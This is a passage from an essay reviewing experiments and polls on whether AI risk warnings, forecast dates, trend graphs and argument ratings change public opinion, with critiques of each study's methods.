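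These comments are anecdotes from a small, outspoken minority. Readers who disliked the graphs had more reason to write about them than readers who did not object to them. People also may not know what changed their minds. None of these readers said that a curve had convinced them, but Unirt's experience shows that someone can recognize a graph's flaws and still come away interested in the subject.

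The hostility to Urban's essay is barely visible in the results. PedroS, who judged it the most widely loathed essay in the original discussion, was surprised that so few of its readers had become less concerned. Change could be measured only for people who took the pretest, about 360 per essay if the groups were equal. The 7.2 per cent of Urban's readers who became less concerned would then be about 26 people, compared with about 16 at the average rate for the other three AI essays. The difference of ten people is consistent with bad graphs driving some readers away, but could also be due to chance.

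### What the comparison can show about graphs

The four AI essays differed in length, tone, arguments and graphs, so their similar average scores neither show nor rule out an effect of Urban's curves. If the curves had raised his readers' concern by 0.3 points and his jokes and loose argument had lowered it by 0.3, his essay would have scored about the same as a more sober one without curves. The same would be true if the curves had put readers off and his lively writing had made up for it, or if neither the curves nor the style had mattered.

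The experiment could also have missed moderate differences between the essays. With about 725 readers per essay and an assumed standard deviation of 2.5 points, two averages would need to differ by about a quarter of a point for the difference to be distinguishable from chance. That is a large difference given that the whole effect of an essay may have been less than half a point.

Alexander tentatively recommended Urban's essay, mostly by elimination. His own essay had produced fewer of the largest increases in concern, the effect of Cantor's had shrunk over the month, and some participants had said that Cohen's repelled them. He warned that he might be reading too much into noise. His recommendation is therefore not evidence that Urban's essay, the one with the growth curves, was the most persuasive.

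The result is also hard to apply to lay readers of trend graphs because most participants already knew the argument, and some could spot a dubious curve fitted on a logarithmic axis. People without that background might believe the graph more readily, or might not understand it. To isolate the effect of the curves, Alexander would have had to give some of Urban's readers a copy without them. Asking what year they expected human-level AI would also have detected changes that his question about 2100 could miss.

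## Later experiments with AI warnings and arrival dates

Most participants in Scott Alexander's 2016 essay test already knew the argument for AI risk. Later researchers used samples closer to the general public and gave people a predicted arrival date, a few headlines or a short news article before asking their opinion. Warnings that described harm changed opinion by small to moderate amounts. Predictions that AI would arrive soon, which a trend graph most directly supplies, had very little effect on opinion.

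### Three dates for transformative AI

In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang surveyed 2,440 American adults and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups read that experts expected "transformative AI" in a particular year, which was 2026 for one group, 2030 for another and 2060 for the third. They also read that advances in machine learning and robotics could replace many workers, from software engineers and legal clerks to teachers and nurses. The fourth group received no timeline. Everyone then estimated when AI would automate their own job and other people's, rated their worry about losing their job, and gave their views on several policies.

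Menon and Zhang published the results in *The Journal of Politics* as *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). Shorter timelines generally did not increase concern about job loss, and they did not increase support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. When pooled, the three groups that had read a date were more concerned about technological unemployment than the control group but had the same policy preferences.

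UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that people who read about rapid AI development expected automation somewhat sooner, but not enough to change their outlook meaningfully. It describes the increase in worry as modest. Only the group that read the most distant date, 2060, was significantly more worried than the control group.

That last result may be partly luck. With about 610 people in each group, two groups had to differ by about 0.11 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers spread) to reach statistical significance. Pooling the three date groups and comparing them with the control group lowered that threshold to about 0.09. All three texts could therefore have raised worry by the same small amount, which would have been easier to detect with the groups pooled than with each taken separately.

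The pooled result is also weak evidence about the effect of dates, because all three texts reminded readers that AI might replace teachers and nurses, which could have worried them whatever the year. Only the comparison between 2026, 2030 and 2060 isolates the date, and in that comparison the nearer years had no clearly larger effect.

### Why a nearer date might not worry people

A person can easily give an earlier year on a survey after reading an expert forecast, but worry about a job depends on more than the year. Someone may expect AI to replace many workers by 2035 but think that their own work is safe, that they will have retired, or that they will find something else to do. Policy views don't necessarily change with the date either, since a person who considers a universal basic income unfair will probably oppose it on any timeline.

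Zhang had found the same resistance in three earlier experiments. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *no rage against machines* (2019), making people more aware of automation did not increase their support for policies to prepare workers for it.

Menon and Zhang expected worry to be highest among people who read 2026 and lowest among those who read 2060, but the results did not follow this order. Their hypothesis came from construal level theory, a psychological account of how distance affects judgement. In this theory, a distant event seems abstract, and bringing it closer in time should make the risk feel more pressing. The prediction is especially clear for worry about one's own job, since a worker aged 45 at the time of the survey will be 81 in 2060.

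The account fails if reading "2026" did not make job loss feel close, or if it did but people's opinions did not change as a result. *The As-If Machine* (2026) provides evidence on the second possibility. It reports two experiments, one on science funding and one on satellites, in which an AI system helped people imagine in personal detail how a long-term policy risk might affect them. The exercise made the risks feel 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations closer than reading an expert's text did, but it changed attitudes less reliably, so researchers who make a risk feel close cannot count on changing attitudes too.

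Other evidence fits the theory better. In an experiment Choi published in 2023, people saw more risk in AI when they read that its effects would come in the near future rather than later. The experiment measured perceived risk, not worry about a job or support for a policy, so its result is compatible with Menon and Zhang's.

Menon and Zhang suggested that the 2060 forecast may have raised worry because people found it more credible than a claim that AI would transform work within two years. They did not test this, but it is plausible. A reader who expects widespread automation in 2045, and gives a forecast of 2026 only 5 per cent of the weight in a new estimate, would move the expected date about one year earlier. A forecast of 2060 might be believable enough to convince the same reader that automation is coming, even if it also makes the expected date later.

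If disbelief explains the result, the experiment doesn't show how readers would respond to a trend graph. Menon and Zhang's participants read a date attributed only to unnamed experts. A graph gives a reason for the date, so readers who would dismiss a bare "2026" might take it more seriously after seeing a line of measurements that leads there, or they might equally dismiss the graph. The participants also answered in early 2024, and people who have since watched the technology improve may find a forecast of AI within two years more credible.

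### Headlines about extinction

Critics of AI risk warnings often argue that talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, 2025). They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June.

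Participants in three groups saw five headlines, each with a short opening text. Depending on the group, the headlines were all about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or its benefits. A control group saw no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the New York Times so that only the content would differ between groups.

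They had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, three or four would be significant at the usual 5 per cent level by chance, so they also calculated adjusted p-values, which set a stricter standard. The table gives the effect of the existential-risk headlines compared with no headlines.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
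| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms within ten years | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms if they occur | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

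The headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe. The increase was 6 to 7 per cent of the full range on the five-point scale but only about 3 per cent on the ten-point scale, so the size of the effect depended partly on how Hoes and Gilardi asked the question.

The experiments gave little support to the argument that warnings about extinction distract people from immediate harms. The best evidence for it was a fall in the perceived impact of immediate harms in May, but this narrowly missed the adjusted significance threshold and did not recur in the larger June experiment. In all groups, people rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts these results as evidence against distraction in individual readers, but notes that the warnings could still affect what governments and funders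 pay attention to.

Headlines about extinction also raised ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harms, by about half to two-thirds as much as they raised ratings for existential risks. After adjustment, the increase for immediate harms was significant only in February. If that increase is real, the headlines may have partly led people to view AI more negatively in general, rather than to respond to any particular argument. Alexander suspected something similar when his essays raised answers to several different questions at once.

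Hoes and Gilardi report an increase in "concerns", but their ratings are closer to a measure of belief about risk. People judged how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" a problem, so someone who thought AI could cause a disaster but probably wouldn't might still give a high answer. Hoes and Gilardi recognised that this question mixed different judgements, so they asked about likelihood and impact separately in the later experiments. In the first two experiments they also asked about a petition for responsible AI, and in the second about AI policies, but their article covers only the distraction argument.

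### Articles on AI's benefits and risks

Another team found a larger effect on opinion in an experiment it ran in May 2024 and published in *Science Communication* in 2025. The 3,165 American respondents were matched to the census on age, sex, education, region and race. All of them read a one-sentence definition of AI. The control group read nothing more, while the other two groups each read a mock news article of just over 400 words, one on the benefits of AI and the other on its risks.

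Both articles covered the same everyday subjects. In one, AI improved medical diagnosis, made work more efficient and gave students personal tutoring. In the other, AI made serious errors and increased surveillance, and students no longer learned to write. Respondents then answered on scales from 1 to 7. The table shows how far each group's average differed from the control group's.

| Question | Benefits article | Risks article |
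|---|---|---|
| Will AI be good for jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life? | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| Do AI's benefits outweigh its risks? | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Do you support further development of AI? | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| How important is federal regulation? | No significant change | +0.21 |
| Should scientists understand all the problems before releasing more AI? | No significant change | +0.31 |

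The published text gives identical figures for the second and third questions, which may be a copying error. The risks article had the stronger effect on every question.

An earlier experiment by Brewer, Wilson and colleagues used a single sentence and found much smaller differences. Support for developing AI was 58 per cent among people who read neither message, 59 per cent among those told that AI could solve many of the world's problems, and 55 per cent among those told that it "could spell the end of humanity". The later team thought a full article worked better because it gave more detail. It could also help that few people have settled views on AI. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), who surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, observe that AI has not yet become a strongly polarising issue in advanced democracies, so most readers have no party position to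 defend.

Two features of the design probably made the effects look larger. The main questions were about jobs, health care, safety and education, the same subjects as the articles, so respondents could answer from what they had just read. The team also removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, a rule that could not apply to the control group because it had no article to read. The final control group had 1,330 people, and the other two groups had 829 and 877. Because only the groups with articles lost their least attentive members, the groups may no longer have been alike.

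Even so, the effect on regulation seems to conflict with Menon and Zhang's finding that policy views did not change, though their study could have missed an effect this small. The increase of 0.21 points is about 0.12 standard deviations, calculated from its p-value of 0.008. An effect of that size would have had only an even chance of being significant in one of Menon and Zhang's date groups, and about a 70 per cent chance in all three combined. They found no effect on any of the several policies they asked about, which makes a missed effect less likely but does not rule it out.

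The questions differed too. It is easy for a respondent to call federal regulation important, but a universal basic income is a specific, expensive programme that many Americans already have an opinion about. A warning might well change answers to the general question about regulation but not to the specific one about basic income.

Support for policy can also rise without a rise in perceived risk. Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024), in *Rage Against the Machine?*, had some of 1,041 working-age British adults use generative AI. Afterwards, they did not feel more at risk and were more positive about the technology, but they became more supportive of progressive social policy.

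### A talk at Harvard

Unlike these experiments, a survey at Harvard University measured people's p(doom), before and after a public event on 11 March 2026. The speaker was Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spoke for about 13 minutes on why sufficiently advanced AI could cause human extinction. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, both drawing out his case and raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

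Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed people before and after the event. About 180 people attended, and the analysis covers the 89 who completed both surveys. Respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, assuming AI companies could proceed largely unimpeded. They also rated their confidence in that estimate from 1 to 5, and how far they agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

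| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Median probability | 50% | 70% |
| Mean probability | 50.5% | 56.9% |
| Mean confidence (1–5) | 2.72 | 3.02 |
| Agree that it should be a global priority | 93% | 96% |
| Strongly agree | 73% | 85% |

The rise in the median exaggerates the change. Respondents chose from seven probability bands, and 50 and 70 per cent are the midpoints of two neighbouring bands, so the median could only move in large jumps. The mean rose by 6 percentage points, and 61 per cent of respondents gave the same answer both times.

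Those who had known least about the subject changed most.

| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The 20 per cent of experts who lowered their estimates were only two people. The pattern is clearer in the other groups, and it resembles the result of Alexander's essay test, where estimates rose more among readers who were less familiar with the topic. All the familiarity groups started with similar estimates, so a lower starting point does not explain why the newcomers moved further. But Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event, and people whose opinions had just changed may have decided in hindsight that they had not known much before.

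The survey had no comparison group, so the cause of the change is uncertain. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people who had just heard a speaker argue for a high risk may have felt pressure to report one, though anonymous answers should have reduced that pressure. In the 2016 essay test, half of the placebo readers moved towards concern without reading a text about AI risk.

Kestin and Soares report a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 in favour of an upward shift. It comes from the 35 people who changed their estimate of the probability, 29 upwards and 6 downwards:

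(29/35)^29 · (6/35)^6 / (1/2)^35 ≈ 3,734

The calculation compares the observed split with the split expected if people were equally likely to move in either direction. It rules out chance quite convincingly. But good arguments and a wish to go along with the speaker would both produce a lopsided split, and the ratio does not show which one did.

They also point out that people who raised their estimates tended to become more confident, which they take as a sign that beliefs really changed. But the correlation was weak (0.29), and a person who goes along with a confident speaker may well report both a higher probability and more certainty.

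The audience was also unusual, since people who attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* probably take the subject seriously already. Their median estimate before the event was 50 per cent, compared with 5 per cent among AI researchers asked a similar question in 2023, although the researchers were not asked to assume unimpeded development. Before the event, 93 per cent of the audience already agreed that AI risk should be a global priority, so the event could hardly have increased the number who agreed. About eleven people moved from agreement to strong agreement.

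### Trials in progress and the untested graphs

Fossett and three colleagues registered a trial, *Anticipating AI* (2026), that may bear directly on the argument from trend. Its full title refers to "beliefs about technological progress and learning decisions", so it probably tests whether the progress people expect from AI affects what they choose to learn. The researchers have kept the design and outcomes private so that participants cannot find out what the study is about. The trial was due to run from July 2025 to 30 September 2026, and no results seem to have appeared by early October.

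Bottan and Preuss (2026), in *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, planned to survey 1,500 people in June 2026. One group would watch a video on how technology can replace workers, another would watch one on how it can make workers more productive, and a control group would watch one on unrelated economic theory. Half the participants would also see the words "Thinking about the advances in AI tools…" before the questions. This could help separate the effect of an argument from the effect of being reminded of AI, which the 2016 essay test could not do. Bottan and Preuss have not posted results, and their videos concern the labour market, not the pace of AI progress.

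No published experiment seems to have compared the opinions of people shown METR's time-horizon graph or *AI 2027* with those of a control group. A small change to Menon and Zhang's design would fill much of this gap. If half the people who read each date also saw a graph leading to it, researchers could measure whether the graph made a near date more believable, and whether people who believed the date became more worried.

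### Effects on speed, risk, concern and support

The four studies that tested warnings or dates measured different outcomes. In this table, a dash means that the published results do not include that outcome, and a percentage of a scale is a share of the distance between its lowest and highest answers.

| Study | Speed of progress | Risk | Concern | Support for action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menon and Zhang | Automation expected slightly sooner | – | Slight rise in worry about jobs, with all dates pooled | No detectable change |
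| Hoes and Gilardi | – | Capability for catastrophe up by 6 to 7% of the five-point scale | – | – |
| Risks article in *Science Communication* | – | Expected effects of AI worse by 13% of the scale | – | Importance of regulation up by 3.5% of the scale, support for AI development down by 11% |
| Kestin and Soares | – | p(doom) up by 6 points, without a comparison group | – | Strong agreement on priority up from 73 to 85%, without a comparison group |

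The evidence is strongest for effects on beliefs about risk. Two experiments with control groups found that a short text can change these beliefs, at least for a few minutes, and the Harvard survey suggests the same. But the *Science Communication* article dealt with everyday harms, so Hoes and Gilardi's is the only one of the controlled experiments that shows an effect on beliefs about catastrophe.

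Only Menon and Zhang provide evidence on speed, having asked when AI would take over jobs. This is an indirect measure of expectations about AI, because a reader may believe that AI is improving quickly but that employers will be slow to use it. Concern has been studied least. Menon and Zhang measured worry about unemployment, but none of the four studies reports how worried people were about an AI catastrophe, which was the main question in Alexander's test.

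Reading about harms changed people's support for action when the question was general, but reading different arrival dates did not detectably change their support for particular policies. To find out whether the text or the question made the difference, researchers would have to test both kinds of text with both kinds of question in one experiment.

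## Asking people to rate AI risk arguments

Asking people which warnings about AI they find convincing is quicker than testing the warnings on separate groups. The answers measure perceived persuasiveness (how convincing people say a message is), which differs from actual persuasiveness (how far the message changes their measured opinion). In a series of polls that recorded both, the two were only loosely related, and studies of other topics give more reason to doubt that ratings identify the most persuasive message.

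In 2022, Vael Gates had machine-learning researchers rate introductory texts on AI safety, an early use of ratings in this field. These readers were specialists, so their preferences are a poor guide to what convinces lay readers.

### The AI Impacts polls

In 2024 Katja Grace and Nathan Young collected ten arguments for AI risk for the wiki of AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI. They wondered whether the arguments they found weakest would also fail to convince the public, so they polled about 570 Americans in four rounds, the largest with 500 people. In their write-up, *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, they call the polls "small and scrappy" and warn that they did no careful analysis or error checking.

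Each participant first estimated p(doom), assuming that humanity develops very advanced AI. They then read one of eleven arguments, said whether they understood it and what they thought of it, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated p(doom) again. One of the eleven arguments was a control about AI and music.

In the largest round, 20 per cent of people raised their estimate, 15 per cent lowered it and 65 per cent kept it the same. The ten real arguments raised p(doom) by about 1.3 percentage points on average, a small change given that estimates averaged 24 per cent, with a median of 11 per cent.

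The arguments may not have pushed people upwards overall. With 500 participants, the percentages mean that about 100 people moved up and 75 moved down. If everyone who moved had been equally likely to go either way, a gap at least that large would occur about 7 per cent of the time.

Counterarguments had a more striking effect. In the first round, Grace and Young listed short objections under each argument, and most people who changed their estimates lowered them, often while saying they found the argument fairly compelling. Of the 40 people who saw objections, 21 lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 kept them the same. When Grace and Young removed the objections in the second and fourth rounds, estimates rose overall.

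A split at least as uneven as 21 to 7 would occur by chance about 1 per cent of the time. However, Grace and Young compared separate rounds rather than randomly assigning readers to see objections, so other differences between the rounds may have contributed. The result also suggests one way ratings and opinions can differ. A reader may find an argument fairly good but the objections to it better, and the rating covers only the argument, while the new p(doom) reflects both.

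### Text boxes, sliders and buttons

Participants entered their probabilities by typing a number, moving a slider or clicking a button for a range such as 5–25 per cent. People who used buttons gave substantially lower first estimates. Young suspected that the buttons for "less than 1 per cent" and "1–5 per cent" made low answers seem more acceptable, and Grace agreed.

People changed their estimates most often when they answered with a slider, both upwards and downwards, probably because those who had forgotten their first number could not easily select it again. AI Impacts found it surprising that people changed their estimates about as often with buttons as with a text box. Each button covers a range and hides any change within it, so a change from 6 to 24 per cent does not show up, but a change from 24 to 26 per cent does.

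Even the average rise of 1.3 points depends partly on how Grace converted the ranges on the buttons into single numbers. Grace used roughly the geometric mean of each range, so a person who switched from 1–5 per cent to 5–25 per cent counted as moving from 2.2 to 11.2 per cent, a rise of 9 points. With midpoints, the same switch would have counted as a rise from 3 to 15 per cent, or 12 points.

These differences suggest that many lay readers do not have a settled p(doom) for a survey to measure. A researcher can still compare two arguments if everyone answers in the same format, but comparing an average from a slider poll with one from a button poll is much less reliable.

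### The argument about music

Grace and Young's control argument was only that AI might contribute substantially to music production. They introduced it with the same words as the real arguments, as a reason to think that advanced AI might threaten humanity. It ranked third from the bottom for raising p(doom) and third from the top for being compelling.

One explanation is that people rated a different claim from the one Grace and Young had in mind. As a commenter pointed out, the text was a good argument that AI will contribute to music. Someone could rate it highly for that reason without seeing any danger to humanity. Others may have read quickly or given a polite middling score.

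All eleven arguments had average ratings between 2 and 3, close enough that chance could also have affected the rankings. The third-ranked argument may have scored only slightly higher than the eighth. Scores were also close in a pilot study of messages encouraging students to intervene against sexual assault, *The Development of an Instagram Reel-Based Bystander Intervention Message Among College Students*. One control message scored 3.26 out of 5 for perceived effectiveness, just above one of the real messages at 3.19, although the other two controls came last.

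Some answers in the AI Impacts polls were hard to interpret. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 but cut their p(doom) from 26 per cent to zero, and their written comment did not explain why.

### Which arguments raised p(doom)

The next table groups the arguments by their poll results. Its descriptions summarise the versions in AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*.

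| Effect on p(doom) | Arguments |
|---|---|
| Raised it most | AI helps some people bring about a future that others consider catastrophic. AI speeds up the development of other dangerous technologies. Events move too fast for people to control. |
| In the middle | AI dominates humans as humans dominate other species. Highly capable AI agents pursue goals at odds with human welfare. People hand most decisions to AI because it makes them better. |
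| Near the bottom | People do not understand how AI systems work inside. AI intensifies harmful competition. AI will have large impacts, which generally bring large risks. AI will contribute to music production (the control). |
| Did worst | Experts give human extinction or disempowerment a substantial probability. |

The 500 people were split among eleven arguments, so each argument had only about 45 readers. Even if all eleven had been equally good, chance alone would have put the highest-scoring argument about 28 percentage points ahead of the lowest-scoring one, where the score is the share of readers who moved up minus the share who moved down. The ranking is therefore weak evidence about any single argument.

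The grouping may be more reliable. Grace and Young had considered four of the arguments, including the control, the worst, and all four ended up in the bottom five. Four arguments picked at random would do so only about 1.5 per cent of the time. But the write-up gives no sign that they recorded their picks before seeing the results.

The speed argument, one of the three most successful, comes closest to the argument from a trend graph. It has four steps. Advances in AI will change technology and society very rapidly. People need time to make meaningful choices, so faster change reduces their control. Change could become so fast that human choice hardly matters. If people are no longer choosing the future, it will probably be bad for them.

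A trend graph could support only the first of these steps. The others link speed to control, a link that many texts with trend graphs leave out. The argument contained no doubling time, date or chart, so its good result, even if it is real, does not show that a graph would help. One of the listed objections was that AI might not produce very rapid change, which is the point a graph is supposed to settle. The other was that AI might also speed up the ways people take part in decisions.

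### Why expert opinion may have lowered estimates

Grace was surprised that expert opinion did worst, because people often appeal to it in public debate about AI risk. This may be because many participants had already given a higher number than the expert estimates in either version of the argument. According to a comment on the results, the argument stated that experts put "substantial credence (e.g. 5%)" on human extinction. The wiki's version gives a range of 0.4 to 5 per cent.

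A person who began at the average of 24 per cent and moved a quarter of the way towards 5 per cent would end at about 19 per cent. They would have lowered their estimate because they took the experts' lower figure seriously, not because they rejected the argument. The same commenter thought people had also overstated their fears at first, arguing that the world would look quite different if the median person really expected a one-in-nine chance of extinction.

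Participants' estimates may have fallen because the expert's forecast was low or because people distrust experts on AI. Grace and Young could have tested this by giving some participants the forecast of an expert with a much higher p(doom). That forecast should have raised most estimates if the low number caused the fall, but done little better than the original if distrust did.

People do rate appeals to experts highly in some settings. *Can I Influence You?* developed a scale for perceived persuasiveness. In one of its two studies, an argument from expert opinion had the highest average rating of five message types (5.00, against 3.84 for the lowest). This is compatible with the poll, since a reader who trusts experts may both rate such an argument highly and lower their p(doom) because of it.

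### Choosing the most and least compelling message

Trippenbach and colleagues, who argue that talk of extinction fails to mobilise the public, also tested messages on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. They wrote three short messages on each of six themes to find out which would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They used MaxDiff, a survey method in which respondents repeatedly pick the most and least compelling item from small sets.

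Each person answered 15 questions, and each question showed four of the 18 messages at random. A person therefore saw 60 messages in all, or each message about 3.3 times, and the whole sample saw each message about 3,500 times. A simple way to score a message is

score = (times picked as most compelling − times picked as least compelling) / times shown

If people saw a message 3,500 times and picked it as most compelling 1,000 times and least compelling 650 times, it would score 0.10. Random variation is small with so many choices, and nobody can inflate the results by calling every message excellent.

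Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Those about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, and those about inequality, mental health and existential risk did worse, with existential risk last overall. In the detailed results, existential risk came last or second to last in most demographic groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24, although Trippenbach and colleagues state in their summary that it did worst in every group.

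MaxDiff scores are relative. Every question adds one pick for "most compelling" and one for "least compelling", so the average score across all messages is zero and some themes must fall below it, however good they are. Suppose 60 per cent of people in one country would sign a petition after reading about jobs and 50 per cent after reading about extinction, while in another country the figures are 6 and 5 per cent. Both countries could produce the same scores, although people in the first would be ten times as likely to sign after reading about extinction.

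Clearer Thinking instead collected absolute ratings, asking people how concerned they were about 16 AI issues. Three-quarters of the issues averaged above "somewhat concerned", and people were more worried about AI's effects on society than on their own lives. Trippenbach and colleagues think existential risk did badly because people see no immediate personal stake in it, but these ratings show that people can worry about AI without an immediate personal stake. They may still prioritize threats that affect them more directly when they have to choose.

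A single message can also lower a theme's average considerably. Mental health scored poorly mainly because of one line, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." Without it, the theme's average was zero. The existential risk theme also had only three messages, so other wordings might have scored better. The moderate result for weapons of mass destruction suggests that people do not dismiss a danger just because it is catastrophic, and that a familiar, concrete danger may score better than a loss of control over AI.

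Trippenbach and colleagues did not measure participants' opinions before or after the test, or whether anyone signed a petition. Jobs won the test but may be a weak theme for mobilising people. Participants in their focus groups cared deeply about jobs, but rarely connected the risk to their own job with political action and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Existential risk messages came last but may still change beliefs, since headlines about extinction did so in the experiments by Hoes and Gilardi.

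The researchers' jobs may have influenced their choice of question and their conclusions. Two of the four are at the Seismic Foundation, whose research tries to identify people likely to take civic action on AI risks, and another is at the campaign agency Blue State. Campaigners have good reason to ask which message to put on a leaflet, but that is a different question from whether an argument convinces people that AI could end humanity. On the other hand, the researchers say that early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, so they had no obvious reason to want such warnings to do badly.

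### Whether high ratings predict changed opinion

Researchers who design health campaigns often use ratings to choose between draft messages, and they have argued for years about whether these ratings predict a message's actual effect. The main evidence that they do is *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness* (2007), which combined earlier studies and found an average correlation of 0.41 between how effective people thought a message was and their attitudes afterwards.

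In 2018 the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe reviewed 151 comparisons between pairs of messages. The message that people rated higher was more persuasive in only 58 per cent of them, which was not significantly better than chance. Across 35 studies, he found practically no correlation between how messages ranked on ratings and on actual persuasiveness.

Both findings can be true because the first compares people and the second compares messages. The next table gives an invented example in which six people each read one of two texts, rate it from 1 to 5, and change their p(doom) by some number of percentage points.

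| Reader | Rating of text A | Change after text A | Rating of text B | Change after text B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resistant | 3 | 0 | 2 | +2 |
| Undecided | 4 | +2 | 3 | +4 |
| Receptive | 5 | +4 | 4 | +6 |
| Average | 4 | +2 | 3 | +4 |

Across all six readers, ratings and changes correlate at 0.45, close to the figure in the health studies. But Text A has a higher average rating than the other text and only half its effect. The correlation arises because receptive people give higher ratings and change more, whichever text they read.

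O'Keefe later suggested that ratings may reflect the people giving them more than the messages. A smoker who is already planning to quit will probably find most anti-smoking ads convincing, and is also more likely to quit afterwards even if the ads have no effect. Similarly, people who are already worried about AI may give high ratings to any warning about it. So a correlation between liking METR's graph and worrying about AI would not show that the graph caused the worry.

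*Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* defends the use of ratings by citing newer randomised studies. In one, by Ma and colleagues, anti-vaping ads that people had rated as more persuasive left them less inclined to vape much later. The usefulness of ratings may depend on how much the messages differ. If one text is excellent and another incomprehensible, ratings will probably reveal it.

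When competent writers produce several versions of a message, the versions usually differ little in persuasiveness, so ratings have little difference to detect. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* finds these small differences across the research on message design, and adds that the effects vary a great deal from one case to the next. For example, in *The effects of short messages encouraging prevention behaviors*, a series of studies early in the Covid-19 pandemic, several short messages scored significantly higher than a control in preliminary ratings. In the first test on separate groups, four messages each made people more willing to follow health advice than no message did, but none consistently did better than a standard public health message.

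Professional experience does not reliably help people predict which messages will persuade. Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024), in *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, asked political practitioners and members of the public to predict which of 172 messages on 21 issues persuaded people most. Both groups did barely better than chance, and the practitioners were no better than the public. Kalla concluded in a press release, *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (AlphaGalileo), that people who write political messages for a living have "fairly poor intuitions" about what works.

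Experts did somewhat better in *Politicizing mask-wearing*, where 1,034 people predicted the effects of seven messages about face masks. Academics and practitioners were more accurate than laypeople, and the predictions did correlate with the results, but all three groups overestimated the messages' effects. A writer could easily overestimate the effect of a favourite chart in the same way.

Measuring opinion directly is more reliable than asking people to rate arguments, and researchers do not have to wait to see what people do. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes*, which draws on 317 studies, found that differences between messages were very similar whether researchers measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour. So if one version of an AI warning changes attitudes more than another, it will probably also change behaviour more.

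### Rating a trend graph

Asking lay readers how convincing they find METR's graph could make it seem more persuasive about AI risk than it is. Someone may admire the measurements and still see no danger in AI, just as people could find the music argument compelling without becoming more worried. A better question would name the conclusion, by asking how convincing the graph is as evidence that AI could threaten humanity, though the answers would still measure only how persuasive people think the graph is.

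Ratings could also make a graph look less persuasive than it is. Asking people to judge a chart encourages them to look for faults, and a reader may criticise the axis but still come to expect advanced AI sooner. One reader in the 2016 essay test criticised Tim Urban's graphs but still came away interested in AI risk.

A graph can also contain a number that lowers a reader's estimate, as the experts' 5 per cent probably did. Suppose a reader expects AI to do a month of human work by the end of 2026, and a graph shows this happening in 2028. If the reader trusts the graph, they will expect it later and may become less worried. Researchers who count only increases in concern would conclude that the graph had failed to persuade the reader, although the reader had believed it.

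An experiment could separate these cases by comparing the same text with and without a graph, if researchers asked about timelines, p(doom) and worry before asking for any ratings. A rating given first might influence the later answers, because people like to appear consistent. The ratings would still help show whether the readers who admired the graph were the ones whose opinions differed from those of text-only readers. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest adding images to future message tests.

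Such a test would need far more people per version than the AI Impacts polls had per argument. If individual changes in p(doom) have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, which is only a guess, researchers would need about 880 people per version for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 2-point difference. Political campaigns already run tests of roughly that size. *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 146 experiments in which American campaigns tested 617 ads on more than 500,000 people, or over 800 per ad on average.

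## Errors in before-and-after tests of essays

The simplest way to test an essay on AI risk is to ask people for their opinion, have them read the essay and ask again. The change in their answers combines the essay's effect with several kinds of error. Subtracting the change in a group that read a placebo essay removes errors that affect both groups equally. Other errors affect one group more than the other, or come from who takes part and how the researcher words the questions.

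### Demand effects

Readers who guess that a researcher hopes to see more concern may report more of it, which inflates the measured rise. To measure these demand effects, Mummolo and Peterson (*Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, 2018) repeated five well-known political science experiments with more than 12,000 people and told a random subset of participants what result the researchers expected. In one experiment, people chose between news stories, and some first read that the researchers expected them to prefer outlets friendly to their own party.

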